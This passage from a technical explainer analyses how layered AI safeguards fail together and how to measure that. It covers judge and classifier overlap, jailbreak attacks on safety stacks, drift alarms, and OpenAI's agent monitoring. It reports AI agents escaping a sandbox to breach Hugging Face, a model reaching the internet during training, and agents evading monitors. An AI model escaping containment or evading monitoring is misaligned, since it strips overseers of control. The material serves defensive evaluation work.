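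Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the harmful actions. If their errors were independent, both would have missed the same action in 1.1% of cases, or about six actions. Instead, they both missed 29, or 5.2%, and the correlation between their misses was about 0.43. The rules missed 13.4%, more than either of those judges, but the rules and one of the judges both missed only seven actions, or 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. Adding a second judge therefore cut the misses in half, while adding the rules cut them by almost nine-tenths.

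Yang turns such results into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent layers, each with the average failure rate of the real ones, that would produce the observed joint miss rate. The average is geometric, which for two layers is the square root of p₁p₂. The formula is

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(geometric mean failure rate)

For the two judges this gives

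ln(0.0518) ÷ ln(0.1054) ≈ 1.32,

so together they are worth about one and a third independent layers. The classifier and model on the invented service are worth 1.40 at the starting point. If the failures overlapped completely, two equally accurate layers would score exactly 1. Two layers of unequal accuracy would score slightly more, because the geometric mean is then worse than the better layer's own rate.

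Yang reports every result with requests for human review counted two ways, because the right way to count them depends on whether a human is there to respond.

| Layers | Equivalent layers, review counts as caught | Equivalent layers, review counts as missed |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 1.21–1.57 | 1.22–1.44 |
| Three Claude judges | 1.47 | 1.46 |
| All four judges | 1.79 | 1.65 |
| Rules and one judge | 1.80–2.13 | 1.86–2.09 |
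| Rules and all four judges | 2.25 | 2.77 |

With reviews counted as missed, four judges together are worth less than the rules combined with any single judge. The bottom row is a rough estimate because only two of the 560 harmful actions got past all five layers. Using judges from different companies helped little. A later test paired a DeepSeek model with each of the other judges, and these pairs scored 1.26 to 1.34 with reviews counted as missed, about the same as pairs of Claude models.

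### Escalations and an unrequested model version

GPT-5.5 sent 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a human reviewer, while the other judges each sent between 2 and 17. If every escalated action counts as caught, GPT-5.5 missed 1.4% of the harmful actions and was the most accurate judge. Its miss rate rises to 9.8% if the escalated actions all count as missed, and would be 2.3% if the reviewer correctly stopped 90% of them.

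Five of Yang's conclusions reversed depending on whether reviews counted as catches, and counting them favoured GPT-5.5 each time. For example, adding GPT-5.5 to the three Claude judges seemed to catch 21 more harmful actions, but eight of those were escalations. The same choice applies to any product that sends flagged actions to a review queue. If nobody works through the queue, a judge that escalates all uncertain cases can look accurate in a test but prevent very little harm.

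Yang requested Opus 5 for the judges, but the older Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches of actions. In 36 of these, the only sign of the swap was a log field recording which model had replied. The swap affected 79% of the harmful actions in one part of the test set and 32% in another. Yang had planned to exclude batches from the minority version, but that would have left only 279 of the 560 harmful actions, so the main results include both versions.

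To check the effect, Yang reran the Claude judges with fixed versions. Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 harmful actions and raised false alarms on 76 harmless ones. In the earlier run, the newer Sonnet 5 had missed 95 and raised 4 false alarms. The judges received the tasks differently in the two runs, so the version may not account for the whole difference. The overlap hardly changed, with pairs of judges scoring 1.20 to 1.37 and the rules with one judge scoring 1.88 to 2.18. Changing the version here affected how often a single layer failed far more than how much its failures overlapped with those of the other judges.

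### How far the rule result extends

Independence helps little if a layer misses too many cases. One part of Yang's test set covers cloud accounts, software build systems and similar areas that the rules did not target, and there the rules missed 46 of 87 harmful actions (52.9%). They missed only about 6% on the other two parts, but the project had tuned the rules on one of those parts and added rules for cases they missed on the other. A layer that misses 53% of cases lets through about half of what the other layer misses, even if the two fail independently.

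The rules and judges also overlapped more on outside data. Yang ran the rules and the three Claude judges on 558 risky shell commands from RedCode, a test set built by another team, and every layer missed most of them. The rules' overlap with the judges was about halfway between independence and complete overlap, which was still less than the judges' overlap with each other.

Yang found no significant correlation between rules and judges on the main data but did not prove independence. Seven joint misses in 560 are consistent with a true joint-miss rate of about 0.5% to 2.6%, so the layers could fail together almost twice as often as independence predicts. Yang also set in advance a range that would count as near-independence but, after correcting for multiple comparisons, could not show that any of the four rule-and-judge pairs fell within it.

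More data would narrow the range, but the amount needed grows quickly as layers improve. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software requires. The invented service has a milder form of the problem. Labelling all of its harmful traffic for ten weeks would give 100,000 conversations. If the model fails on 0.1% of harmful conversations and the classifier misses 5%, independence predicts five joint misses in that sample.

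Nobody in Yang's study was trying to get past the layers, either. An attacker who knows the rules can write a command that matches none of them, then focus on finding wording that also gets past the judge.

### Shared difficulty or shared mechanism

Two judges may miss the same action because it would be hard for anyone to recognise, or because the judges are built alike and share a blind spot. A judge with different training would help with a shared blind spot, but might do no better on actions that are hard for anyone to recognise.

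Yang tried to separate the explanations by comparing joint misses among actions of similar difficulty, scoring each action's difficulty as the share of the other layers that missed it. When the score was based on only the other two judges, difficulty accounted for 54% or 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on how reviews were counted. When the score also included the rules, the figures fell to 32% and 48%, and the data give no way to tell which score is right.

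A better score of the same kind would not fully solve the problem. If all chat models misread a certain command because they learned from similar text, most of the other judges will miss it too, and the command will look difficult even if it is hard only for chat models.

Yang also checked whether judges share a weakness for commands that are encoded or written indirectly. Both judges in a pair missed these commands less often than other commands, the opposite of what a shared weakness would produce. But each pair had at most three joint misses among these commands, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

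On the main data, the rules and the judges failed together less often than would be expected if some actions were hard for every kind of check. Difficulty therefore seems to depend at least partly on the method, as in Littlewood and Miller's version of the model. The RedCode results fit this view less well, because most of the overlap between rules and judges there did follow the difficulty score.

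Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that shared origins make the overlap worse. Models can share training data, base weights, safety training and surrounding software, and using a different vendor removes only some of this sharing. Ghanem cites Goel and colleagues, who found that the errors of different models become more correlated as the models become more capable. If this holds for safety judges, upgrading every layer could make the layers more accurate but less independent.

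The argument applies directly to products whose classifiers are closely related to the main model, as some of Anthropic's are. If the main model misreads a disguised request, such a classifier might misread it too. Ghanem's wider claim is that AI systems that write, defend and test software will all fail together if they share their origins. He presents this as a hypothesis that nobody has yet measured across all three roles. He recommends testing each pair of components on known flaws and repeating the test whenever a model changes.

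### Training methods with common failure conditions

The model's safety training counts as one layer on the invented service, but developers can combine several training methods, and these may also fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare seven methods for making a model's behaviour match its developers' intentions. They calculate that if ten methods each have a 10% chance of failing and are independent, the probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion. That probability rises to 10% if their failures coincide perfectly.

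Dung and Mai then ask which of seven conditions could make each method fail:

- The method costs so much money or performance that developers decline to use it.
- AI capabilities advance very far or in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to pretend that they share their developers' goals.
- AI systems collude with each other.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly.
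- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing one.
- A model behaves well on situations like those in its training but dangerously on others.

| Method | How it works | Conditions that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Training rewards answers that human raters prefer | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | Another model rates the answers against written principles | 6 |
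| Weak-to-strong generalization | A less capable supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 |
| Debate | Two models argue opposing sides and a human picks the winner | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and alter concepts in the model's activations | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A human splits hard tasks into parts for weaker models, and a stronger model learns from the combined result | 2 |
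| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but is not built to pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |

The two kinds of feedback training and weak-to-strong generalization share five failure conditions, all except cost and collusion. These three methods also fit most easily into how companies train models now. Combining them would give little protection if any of the five conditions held. Debate and representation engineering share only dangerous generalization, so Dung and Mai see promise in combining them, if they are compatible. No one has yet shown that debate works in a highly capable general model.

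Dung and Mai based the counts on argument rather than experiment, and they call the analysis exploratory. Some entries are debatable even by their own account. Their table lists iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but they write that it may be prone to both, which would raise its count from two to four. Two methods that share a failure condition also don't necessarily have a high φ, since both could fail against a deceptive model without failing against the same one.

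The conditions work on a larger scale than the hard cases in Yang's study. A jump in capability affects every request that the new model handles, while an encoded command is only one action. The jump could also weaken several layers at once. If a developer installs a new model that refuses less reliably and whose activations no longer suit an old probe, both failure rates rise on the same day. The bottom row of the table for the invented service shows this case, with 880 harmful outcomes a week at φ = 0.3.

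### What a correlated layer still adds

Extra layers can still help when their failures overlap. When any one layer can stop a harmful case, adding another can't increase the number of misses, and it reduces that number if it catches anything the others let through. At φ = 0.3, the model on the invented service still prevents harm in 254 of the 500 conversations the classifier misses. It would prevent harm in none of them only if φ were at its maximum of 0.69.

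Ron and colleagues found that diversity had a practical benefit even when programs shared many of their failures. Single programs failed on an average of 387 of the million tests, while groups of three with a majority vote failed on 131, about two-thirds fewer. If the programs had failed independently at the same average rate, the groups would have failed on fewer than one. Ghanem reports a similar pattern from Nogueira and colleagues, who combined programs from different models in groups of five and got less than half the improvement in reliability that independent failures would have given.

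A layer's accuracy when tested alone is a poor guide to what it adds to other layers. Yang took every group of three judges and counted how many more harmful actions adding another layer would catch, with reviews counted as misses. On average, the rules caught about 21 more and a fourth judge caught between five and six. Yang then added a pack of cloud-security rules, which cut the rules' own misses by a fifth but caught nothing that any group of three judges had let through. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86% of harmful actions by itself but caught a few that groups of three judges had let through.

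A developer can use the formula to work out how much accuracy they could give up for independence. Suppose the classifier on the invented service misses 5% of harmful conversations, and the developer can add either a second classifier that misses 10% with a φ of 0.3 or an unrelated check with a φ of zero. The second classifier would leave 246 joint misses a week. The unrelated check would leave 100 if it missed 20% of harmful conversations, and 250 if it missed half. Dung and Mai draw the same conclusion for research, where they would often favour a method with unusual failure conditions over one that fails less often but in the usual ways.

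Extra layers also add false positives, because any one of them can flag a conversation. If the new check on the invented service wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless conversations, independently of the first classifier, it would add about 9,980 false flags a week. Overlap reduces the number of interruptions, since two layers that wrongly flag the same conversation interrupt the user only once.

The greater danger is that developers accept a weak layer because they rely on the others. Knight and Leveson describe how supporters of N-version programming argued that each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be, since the vote would make up for it. One suggestion was to buy the versions by mail order from hobbyists. A developer who lets a classifier's detection rate slip from 95% to 80%, on the grounds that the model refuses most harmful requests anyway, is making a similar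 assumption. On the invented service, that drop would lead to 150 more harmful outcomes a week if the layers were independent, but 314 more if φ stayed at 0.3.

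## Testing the assembled system

A developer who knows φ can use the correlation formula to calculate how much harm two layers let through together, but φ can change when the classifier drifts. An end-to-end test measures this without the formula. The developer runs harmful cases through the whole product and counts how many end in harm. Unlike separate scores for each layer, this count includes the effects of one layer changing what the next receives, for instance by adding instructions to the prompt, and of an attacker rewording a request until it gets past the entire system.

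### Three ways to measure overlap

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, separate three quantities that are easy to confuse.

| Quantity | How to measure it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vulnerability | Attack each layer separately, with wording tailored to that layer | Can an attacker get the same harmful requests past each layer? |
| Joint failure on one input | Send identical prompts to every layer | Do the layers fail on the same message? |
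| Residual of the assembled stack | Attack the complete system | What does an attacker get past the product? |

One wording of a request might get past a rule filter, and a quite different wording might get past a classifier. The two layers then share a vulnerability to that request, but neither wording gets past both if each layer stops the one that got past the other. The correlation formula needs results on identical inputs, such as Yang's counts for the checks on coding agents. Even those results don't predict the residual of the assembled stack if an early layer alters the input of a later one.

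Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three quantities with seven safeguards:

- A likelihood filter blocks wording that the main model finds improbable.
- A token statistic flags unusual sequences of tokens.
- One linear probe works on activations from the middle of the main model's network.
- Another linear probe works on activations from an early part of the network.
- A guard model with 8 billion parameters classifies both the request and the answer.
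- A refusal prompt adds instructions that encourage the main model to refuse.
- A perturbation check sends the main model several slightly altered copies of a request, sorts the answers into refusals and compliant ones, and returns an answer from the larger group.

The main experiments used Vicuna-7B, which has weak safety training, and were repeated with Llama-2-7B-chat, which refuses far more often. An automated attack program, given the identity of the safeguard in use, tried to obtain answers to 100 harmful requests from a public test set. Each attack ran three times from different random starting points.

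On Vicuna, the attack succeeded in 74% of attempts with no safeguard. The guard model cut this to 3%, and the perturbation check cut it to 65%. None of the other five safeguards made a measurable difference when used alone.

### The no-safeguard control

When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the safeguards one at a time, the safeguards appeared to fail together mainly because the attack kept succeeding on the same requests, rather than because they shared a serious weakness. Failures in the pairs that did not include the guard model had correlations of 0.49 to 0.65. As a control, they also attacked Vicuna three times with no safeguard, and the correlations between successes in any two of those runs ranged from 0.56 to 0.66, with an average of 0.62. No pair of safeguards exceeded that average by more than 0.03.

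After Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often the unprotected model answered each request, the average correlation among these pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171. Eckhardt and Lee described the same effect of difficulty in software. A joint failure does the same damage whatever caused it, but the cause affects the choice of remedy. If the overlap comes from requests that the model answers readily, improving the model's training could help more than replacing one weak safeguard with another.

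The control needs several runs. On Llama-2, the attack succeeded on only about 15 of the 100 requests. After two runs, Alotaibi and Ahmed had a control correlation of 0.50, which no pair of safeguards exceeded, and this seemed to confirm the Vicuna result. A third run added correlations of 0.24 and 0.17, which lowered the average to 0.30 and left the comparison inconclusive. Adjusting for difficulty also removed only 34% of the correlation on Llama-2, compared with 71% on Vicuna.

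Tests on identical inputs need the same control. Alotaibi and Ahmed collected 800 prompts from all the attacks in one run and sent each through every safeguard with the model behind it. On Vicuna, the likelihood filter and the early probe had a correlation of 1, but only because neither blocked any prompts. Both passed every prompt to the same model, so the outcomes were the same as with no safeguard.

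Counts of blocked prompts can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making a less useful safeguard look better than a more useful one. On Llama-2, the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but the outcomes still correlated at 0.965 with those of the unprotected model because most of the blocked prompts would have failed anyway. The token statistic blocked only 295 prompts but changed the outcomes much more, reducing the correlation to 0.52.

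### Separate scores and the whole stack

To predict how much the assembled stack would let through, Alotaibi and Ahmed counted the requests on which the attack had succeeded against every safeguard separately. They then attacked the stack itself. These are the results for Vicuna:

| Safeguards in the stack | Predicted from separate tests | Best single safeguard | Assembled stack |
|---|---|---|---|
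| All seven | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47% | 65% | 57% |
| Likelihood filter and token statistic | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 73% | 75% |
| Middle probe and refusal prompt | 67% | 73% | 76% |
| Token statistic and perturbation check | 59% | 65% | 66% |

The six-member stack let through 57% of harmful requests, ten percentage points more than predicted. It was still better than its best member alone, which let through 65%. None of the four pairs improved on its better member. With the guard model in place, too few attacks succeeded to tell whether the result differed from the prediction.

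Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards, but chance in the attack may explain much of it. The prediction counts a request only if several separate attacks on it all succeeded, and an attack that succeeds once may fail the next time. Two attacks on the unprotected model, each with a success rate of 74% and a correlation of 0.62, would both succeed on

0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.67,

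or 67% of requests. That is seven points below the true rate of 74%, with no safeguards to interact. The likelihood filter and the token statistic show a gap of the same size, and neither of them blocked any of the 100 attack prompts in a separate check. For six attacks on the unprotected model, a rough calculation from Alotaibi and Ahmed's estimate of how much difficulty varies gives a figure near 50%, not far from the 47% that they predicted for six safeguards.

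The same problem affects Llama-2, where the six-member stack let through 6.3%, compared with a predicted 1.3%. Alotaibi and Ahmed's advice to attack the assembled stack still holds, because their method of combining separate scores underestimates how much gets through, whatever the cause. But the gap is weak evidence that the safeguards weakened each other.

### False refusals in the stack

The results on harmless requests are better evidence of interaction, because they involve no attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed sent 100 harmless prompts, written as counterparts to the harmful ones, through each safeguard separately and then through the full stack. Vicuna alone refused 8 of them. At least one of the seven safeguards led to a refusal for 60 of them, so the predicted false-refusal rate for the full stack was 60%. The full stack refused 83% in each of three runs, including 23 prompts that had received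 an answer with every safeguard tested separately.

The refusal prompt and the perturbation check both change how the model generates its answer. With the refusal prompt, the model might be just willing to answer a harmless question as originally worded but refuse most of the altered copies. The perturbation check would then return a refusal, although neither safeguard would have caused one alone. The guard model contributed little to the total, since the stack without it refused 82%.

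The assembled stack refused 398 of 400 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. The rate predicted from the separate tests was 90%. On the 100 matched harmless prompts, Llama-2 refused half on its own and all of them with the full stack. Both test sets contain unusually sensitive questions, so a service with ordinary traffic would refuse a far smaller share of requests.

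Some of the false refusals came from a threshold that did not suit the prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the middle probe to flag about 1% of a general collection of instructions, but it then flagged 26% of the matched harmless prompts. A developer who relied on the 1% figure would underestimate false refusals even before combining any layers.

### Errors in the grading

An AI grader decided whether each answer was harmful, and its errors affect every comparison. When it judged the same answer twice, its verdict changed in 4.7% of cases. It also declined to judge 240 of 8,003 answers, and a second grader found 167 of these harmful. If Alotaibi and Ahmed had counted the missing verdicts as safe, the attack would have looked 7 to 9 percentage points less successful against most of the safeguards.

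One of the two researchers then labelled 618 answers without seeing the grader's verdicts. Most were cases on which the grader had given inconsistent verdicts or none. The researcher labelled 494 of the answers harmful, but the automated labels identified only 342 of those (69%). The grader is probably more accurate on clearer cases, and a single reader can also make mistakes. Errors of this size can't explain the guard model's reduction from 74% to 3%, but they could matter for differences of a few percentage points.

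### How far the results extend

The guard model's success depended on the attack. A second automated attack of a different kind got past it in 19% of attempts, compared with 3% for the first, despite trying only about a thirtieth as many prompts. The second attack did much worse than the first against the other six safeguards. Testing with one attack program therefore gives a developer a good estimate of protection against that program, but possibly a poor estimate of protection against others. The same applies to a fixed test set reused for years.

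Vicuna and Llama-2 are small models from 2023, and each attack was a single message. Current products have stronger models and classifiers, longer conversations, and agents that act on their own. The method is also least informative where the safeguards work best, because nobody can calculate a correlation from a layer that never fails. Alotaibi and Ahmed call this an open problem.

### Tests at Anthropic and OpenAI

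Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (late 2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, from the same period, reports that some evaluations of newer systems disable the usual safeguards to measure the model's baseline behaviour. Such a test supplies the model's failure rate in the formula for residual harm. Running it with the safeguards on would measure the outcome for the user.

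Anthropic's method tests entire conversations. According to Business Standard, one AI model plays the user and responds to the model being tested, which fails if any of its responses is inappropriate. In one example, the user gradually seeks help with a romance scam while claiming to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. The questions together reveal the user's aim, even though each may look harmless alone.

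Counting a whole conversation as failed because of one bad answer makes sense when one answer can do the harm. It also makes long conversations fail more often, even if the model does not get worse. A model that gives bad answers 1% of the time, independently, would fail 4.9% of conversations with five answers and 18% of those with twenty. Developers should therefore compare results only between conversations of the same length.

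Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* recommends that researchers measure needless refusals as well as harmful answers. A model that refuses every question about suicide could do well on a test of refusals while leaving a person in crisis without help.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company monitors its own agents. Activation probes come first, followed by a model that reviews the agent's behaviour, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and human responders. OpenAI tests these monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, some of which involve agents that try to evade or disable the monitoring.

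One recording came from July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped a sandbox, a closed test environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the new monitors, when run on the recording, alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face.

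The replay measures the time from the escape to the alert. It can't show whether responders would have stopped the agents, because the recorded agents don't react to an intervention. OpenAI already knew about this incident when it expanded the monitoring, so the replay is weak evidence of how well the monitoring would detect unfamiliar incidents. The replay is also a single trial, and one detection in one trial is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a detection rate as low as 5%.

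A live incident in September tested more of the chain. A model in training used a misconfigured network service to reach the internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a human responder began to review the alert three minutes later, while training was still running. But detected cases don't show how many the monitors missed.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company also tests its containment as a whole by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or escape other security boundaries. OpenAI says it assesses individual safeguards and whether the combined protections are sufficient for a model's capabilities and access.

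Models may recognize a test and change their behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in actual use than in comparable test cases. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in use. The test was more reliable for comparing these models than for estimating how often each would fail in a product.

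### Removing and weakening layers

A drift test can run the same cases through the full product several times, changing one layer each time. The cases should include harmful and harmless requests at several conversation lengths, and the product should have its usual system prompt, tools and interventions. The developer scores the final response the user received or what the agent did, and separately logs which layer intervened. With seven layers, removing each one in turn takes eight runs, including one with all seven in place, while testing every combination would take 128.

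Suppose the developer of the invented chat service tests 1,000 harmful cases. The two layers are the classifier and the main model's safety training. To remove the safety training, the developer uses a version of the model that answers every request.

| Invented example, harmful outcomes in 1,000 harmful cases | Model with safety training | Model without safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on | 25 | 50 |
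| Classifier off | 100 | 1,000 |

Without the safety training, turning off the classifier increases harm twentyfold, from 50 to 1,000. With the safety training, it increases harm only fourfold, from 25 to 100. If the layers failed independently, the factor would be 20 in both columns, and the full system would produce five harmful outcomes instead of 25. An interaction ratio expresses the same comparison:

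interaction ratio = (both layers on × both layers off) ÷ (classifier only × safety training only)

The ratio of observed joint misses to the number expected if the layers failed independently is (25 × 1,000) ÷ (50 × 100) = 5. A ratio of 1 means that the layers fail independently, a higher ratio means that they fail together more often than independent layers would, and a ratio below 1 means that each layer tends to catch what the other misses. The 25 joint misses correspond to a φ of about 0.31, almost the same as in the earlier example.

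A business that buys access to a model usually can't get a version without safety training. It can still fill in the left column, and it can use the classifier's log to count how many of the 1,000 requests the classifier failed to flag. But an output classifier's log is not enough, because it also includes the model's refusals.

Removing a layer shows how much the system depends on it now. To learn what drift would do, the developer can instead weaken the classifier and count the harmful outcomes. For example, the developer can raise the classifier's threshold until it catches only 80% of the harmful cases, so that it misses 200 of the 1,000 instead of 50. If the 150 newly missed cases are typical of the flagged ones, harmful outcomes will rise from 25 to about 37, but the total could reach 100.

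A higher threshold lets through cases that scored just above the old threshold. Real drift may let through different cases, so the developer should also imitate its likely causes. For example, the developer could use an old probe on a new model, put a long stretch of harmless code before the request, or try a newly discovered jailbreak. Each could produce misses that the threshold test does not.

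Some of these tests are dangerous, particularly with agents. Ryan reports that, after its own incidents, Anthropic temporarily stopped many evaluations that gave models internet access and added real-time monitoring to the web-search tests that still needed that access. A developer who removes layers from an agent needs a test environment where the agent's harmful actions can't reach real systems.

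### Adding conversation length

Take the earlier example in which the classifier misses 5% of short harmful conversations and 40% of long ones, and the model fails on 8% and 48%. A test with 1,000 cases of each length would give these results, if the layers fail independently within each length:

| Invented example, harmful outcomes | 1,000 short cases | 1,000 long cases | All 2,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
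| Both layers on | 4 | 192 | 196 |
| Safety training only | 80 | 480 | 560 |
| Classifier only | 50 | 400 | 450 |
| Both layers off | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Interaction ratio | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The ratio is 1 at each conversation length but about 1.6 across all cases, so length accounts for the entire overlap. Improving either layer on long conversations would reduce the harm most. If the ratio had been well above 1 within each length, the developer would have to look for another cause, such as a disguise that gets past both layers.

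Long test cases can't always be identical from run to run. A developer can add the same harmless text before a request every time, but a simulated user responds to what the system does. If the classifier blocks the third message in one run and allows it in another, the rest of the conversation will differ. The developer can keep the opening message and the user's goal the same, but has to repeat each case to find out how much the outcome varies by chance. Running the unchanged system several times serves the same purpose as Alotaibi and Ahmed's control.

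### Comparing two runs on the same cases

Suppose the invented service produces 25 harmful outcomes in 1,000 test cases at launch and 37 on the same cases after an update, because 14 cases became harmful and two stopped being harmful. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, uses only the 16 cases whose outcome changed. If the update had made no real difference, each change would have been equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 2 would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time.

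Totals of 25 and 37 would be much weaker evidence if they came from two different sets of 1,000 cases. One set might contain harder cases, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 12% of the time. Reusing the same cases removes this uncertainty.

Alotaibi and Ahmed used McNemar's test to assess the perturbation check. Among 300 paired attempts, 43 succeeded only without the check and 15 succeeded only with it. A split this uneven would have a probability of 0.03% if the check had no effect. But the 300 attempts were three runs on the same 100 requests, which the test treats as 300 separate cases. At the control correlation of 0.62, three runs on 100 requests estimate the success rate about as precisely as 134 unrelated attempts. The true probabilities are therefore probably higher than those they report. The direction of the gaps between predicted and measured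 results is more certain than the exact probability, because the gap was in the same direction in all 15 comparisons in individual runs.

### How many cases a rare failure needs

A test with no harmful outcomes does not establish that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the probability of no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at the 95% confidence level, which is approximately

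*p* = 3 ÷ *n*.

Showing that a failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases with no failures. If one case fails, the developer needs about 4,750 cases in total to support the same claim, and if two fail, about 6,300.

The full stack of seven safeguards around Llama-2 let through none of 300 attacks. Even if the attacks were independent, the stack's true failure rate could be as high as 1%. Alotaibi and Ahmed report that no attack succeeded within their search budget, and do not claim a failure rate of zero.

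A system that meets the limit can easily fail this kind of test. If its true failure rate is 0.05%, half the permitted maximum, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 cases without a failure. At a true rate of 0.01%, the chance rises to 74%. To pass reliably, developers need either a system far better than the limit or a larger test that allows a few failures.

The developer would need even more cases if the grader missed some harmful outcomes. If it recognized only 69% of them, as in the difficult sample from Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, the developer would need about 4,350 apparently clean cases instead of 3,000. False alarms are easier to handle, because people can check every outcome flagged as harmful when there are only a few. People should also read a sample of the answers that passed, because AI judges may overlook harmful information, as Anthropic has warned, according to Business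 Standard.

The cases must also differ from each other. Thirty requests, each worded 100 ways, do not provide 3,000 independent trials if the outcome depends mostly on the request. The limit applies only to cases like those in the test. An attacker who looks for weak points can succeed much more often than a random sample of past misuse would suggest.

When two layers rarely fail together, the developer can run the main model on only the harmful requests that the classifier misses. Suppose the classifier on the invented service misses 5% of harmful requests, and the developer wants to show that the model fails on fewer than 0.1% of the missed ones. The model has to handle 3,000 missed requests without a failure, which would put the residual harm rate below 0.005%. But finding 3,000 misses takes about 60,000 harmful requests, as many as the service receives in six weeks.

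## Finding drift and missed cases in live traffic

An end-to-end test covers only the cases a developer included. Live traffic can contain harm that nobody anticipated, but it is unlabeled and nearly all of it is harmless. Some search methods need no labels, while others need tens of thousands.

### Alarms on classifier scores

An alarm can go off when the distribution of a classifier's scores changes. But checking for a change after every conversation makes a false alarm more likely. If each check had a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks were independent, 100 checks would produce at least one false alarm 99.4% of the time. Sequential tests account for this repeated checking.

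The main test in Leong's study uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which measures how far apart two sets of numbers are. It has four steps:

1. The developer saves scores from a period of normal operation as a fixed reference.
2. The monitor keeps a moving window of the latest 100 or 200 scores.
3. After each conversation, the monitor goes through every possible score and compares the share of reference scores at or below it with the share of window scores at or below it. The largest difference is the statistic.
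4. The alarm goes off if the statistic exceeds a threshold.

Suppose 90% of the reference scores are at or below 0.2, but only 60% of the scores in the window are. The statistic is then at least 0.30. In one of Leong's configurations the threshold was 0.292, so the alarm would go off.

Leong set the threshold by running the test on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recording the largest statistic in each, and taking the 97th percentile of those 50 values. Each value is the largest from a whole stream, so the method allows for repeated checks, but only over streams of about the same length.

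Leong tested four classifiers. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation are small models with 86 million parameters each, while Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma are language models with 8 billion and 9 billion. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of one new kind: paraphrased harmful requests, requests in Singlish, public jailbreaks, harmful passages inside long harmless texts, or requests with a suffix generated by the automated attack GCG. Leong ran every combination of classifier and prompt type with 20 random seeds and two window sizes, for a total of 800 runs.

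The alarm eventually went off in all 800. Leong counted 694 of them (86.8%) as valid detections, meaning the alarm went off after the change and did not go off on a matching harmless stream. The other 106 failed because of false alarms, not missed changes. With a window of 100, the average delay was 39.7 conversations.

The delay depended on both the classifier and the kind of change. Paraphrased requests set off DeBERTa's alarm after an average of 28 conversations and ShieldGemma's after 86. Llama Guard's alarm went off after 28 conversations for the GCG suffixes and 94 for Singlish. False-alarm rates on harmless streams ranged from 2.0% for Text-Moderation to 9.5% for DeBERTa, but Leong used some of the same prompts to set the thresholds, so these rates are not an independent check.

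This was much easier than finding drift. Most of the new prompts were harmful and the reference was harmless, so even a perfectly accurate classifier would have given the new prompts high scores and set off the alarm. For the long texts, the software cut every prompt to 1,000 characters, which left only harmless text in 200 of the 300 examples, but the alarm still went off. Leong therefore describes the result as detecting a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy.

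### What the alarms miss

When a classifier misses harmful cases with high confidence, it scores them much like harmless ones. Most of the errors in the embedding-noise experiment were of this kind. Leong tested a similar situation with 22 prompts whose GCG suffixes had fooled DeBERTa, and DeBERTa's alarm missed them in 38 of 40 runs. Llama Guard scored the same prompts higher than normal traffic, but its alarm detected them in only 14 of 40 runs, so the set was hard to detect even when the scores moved. The 1,000-character limit had also removed the suffix from four of the prompts.

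Harmful cases are also too rare on most services for statistical drift tests to detect reliably. In a simulation, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test reached an 80% chance of detection only when the new prompts made up at least 20% of traffic. CUSUM and EWMA, which add up small deviations over time, needed only 4% but took more than 900 conversations to detect the change.

On the invented chat service, harmful conversations make up 0.1% of traffic. When the detection rate falls from 95% to 80%, 1,500 more of the 10 million weekly conversations score below the flagging threshold, which raises the share below it by 0.015 percentage points. Even with two full weeks of scores to compare, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would need a gap of about 0.06 points between the cumulative distributions to reach significance at the 5% level. The gap could be wider at other scores, but never more than 0.1 points. A count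 of interventions would show the drop, but not its cause.

Leong's false-alarm rates are per stream of 500 prompts, and 10 million conversations make 20,000 such streams. At a rate of 2%, the developer would get 400 false alarms a week. When Leong mixed general questions, code, creative writing and multi-turn chats, the false-alarm rate for DeBERTa rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the threshold on representative traffic lowered it to 2.6%.

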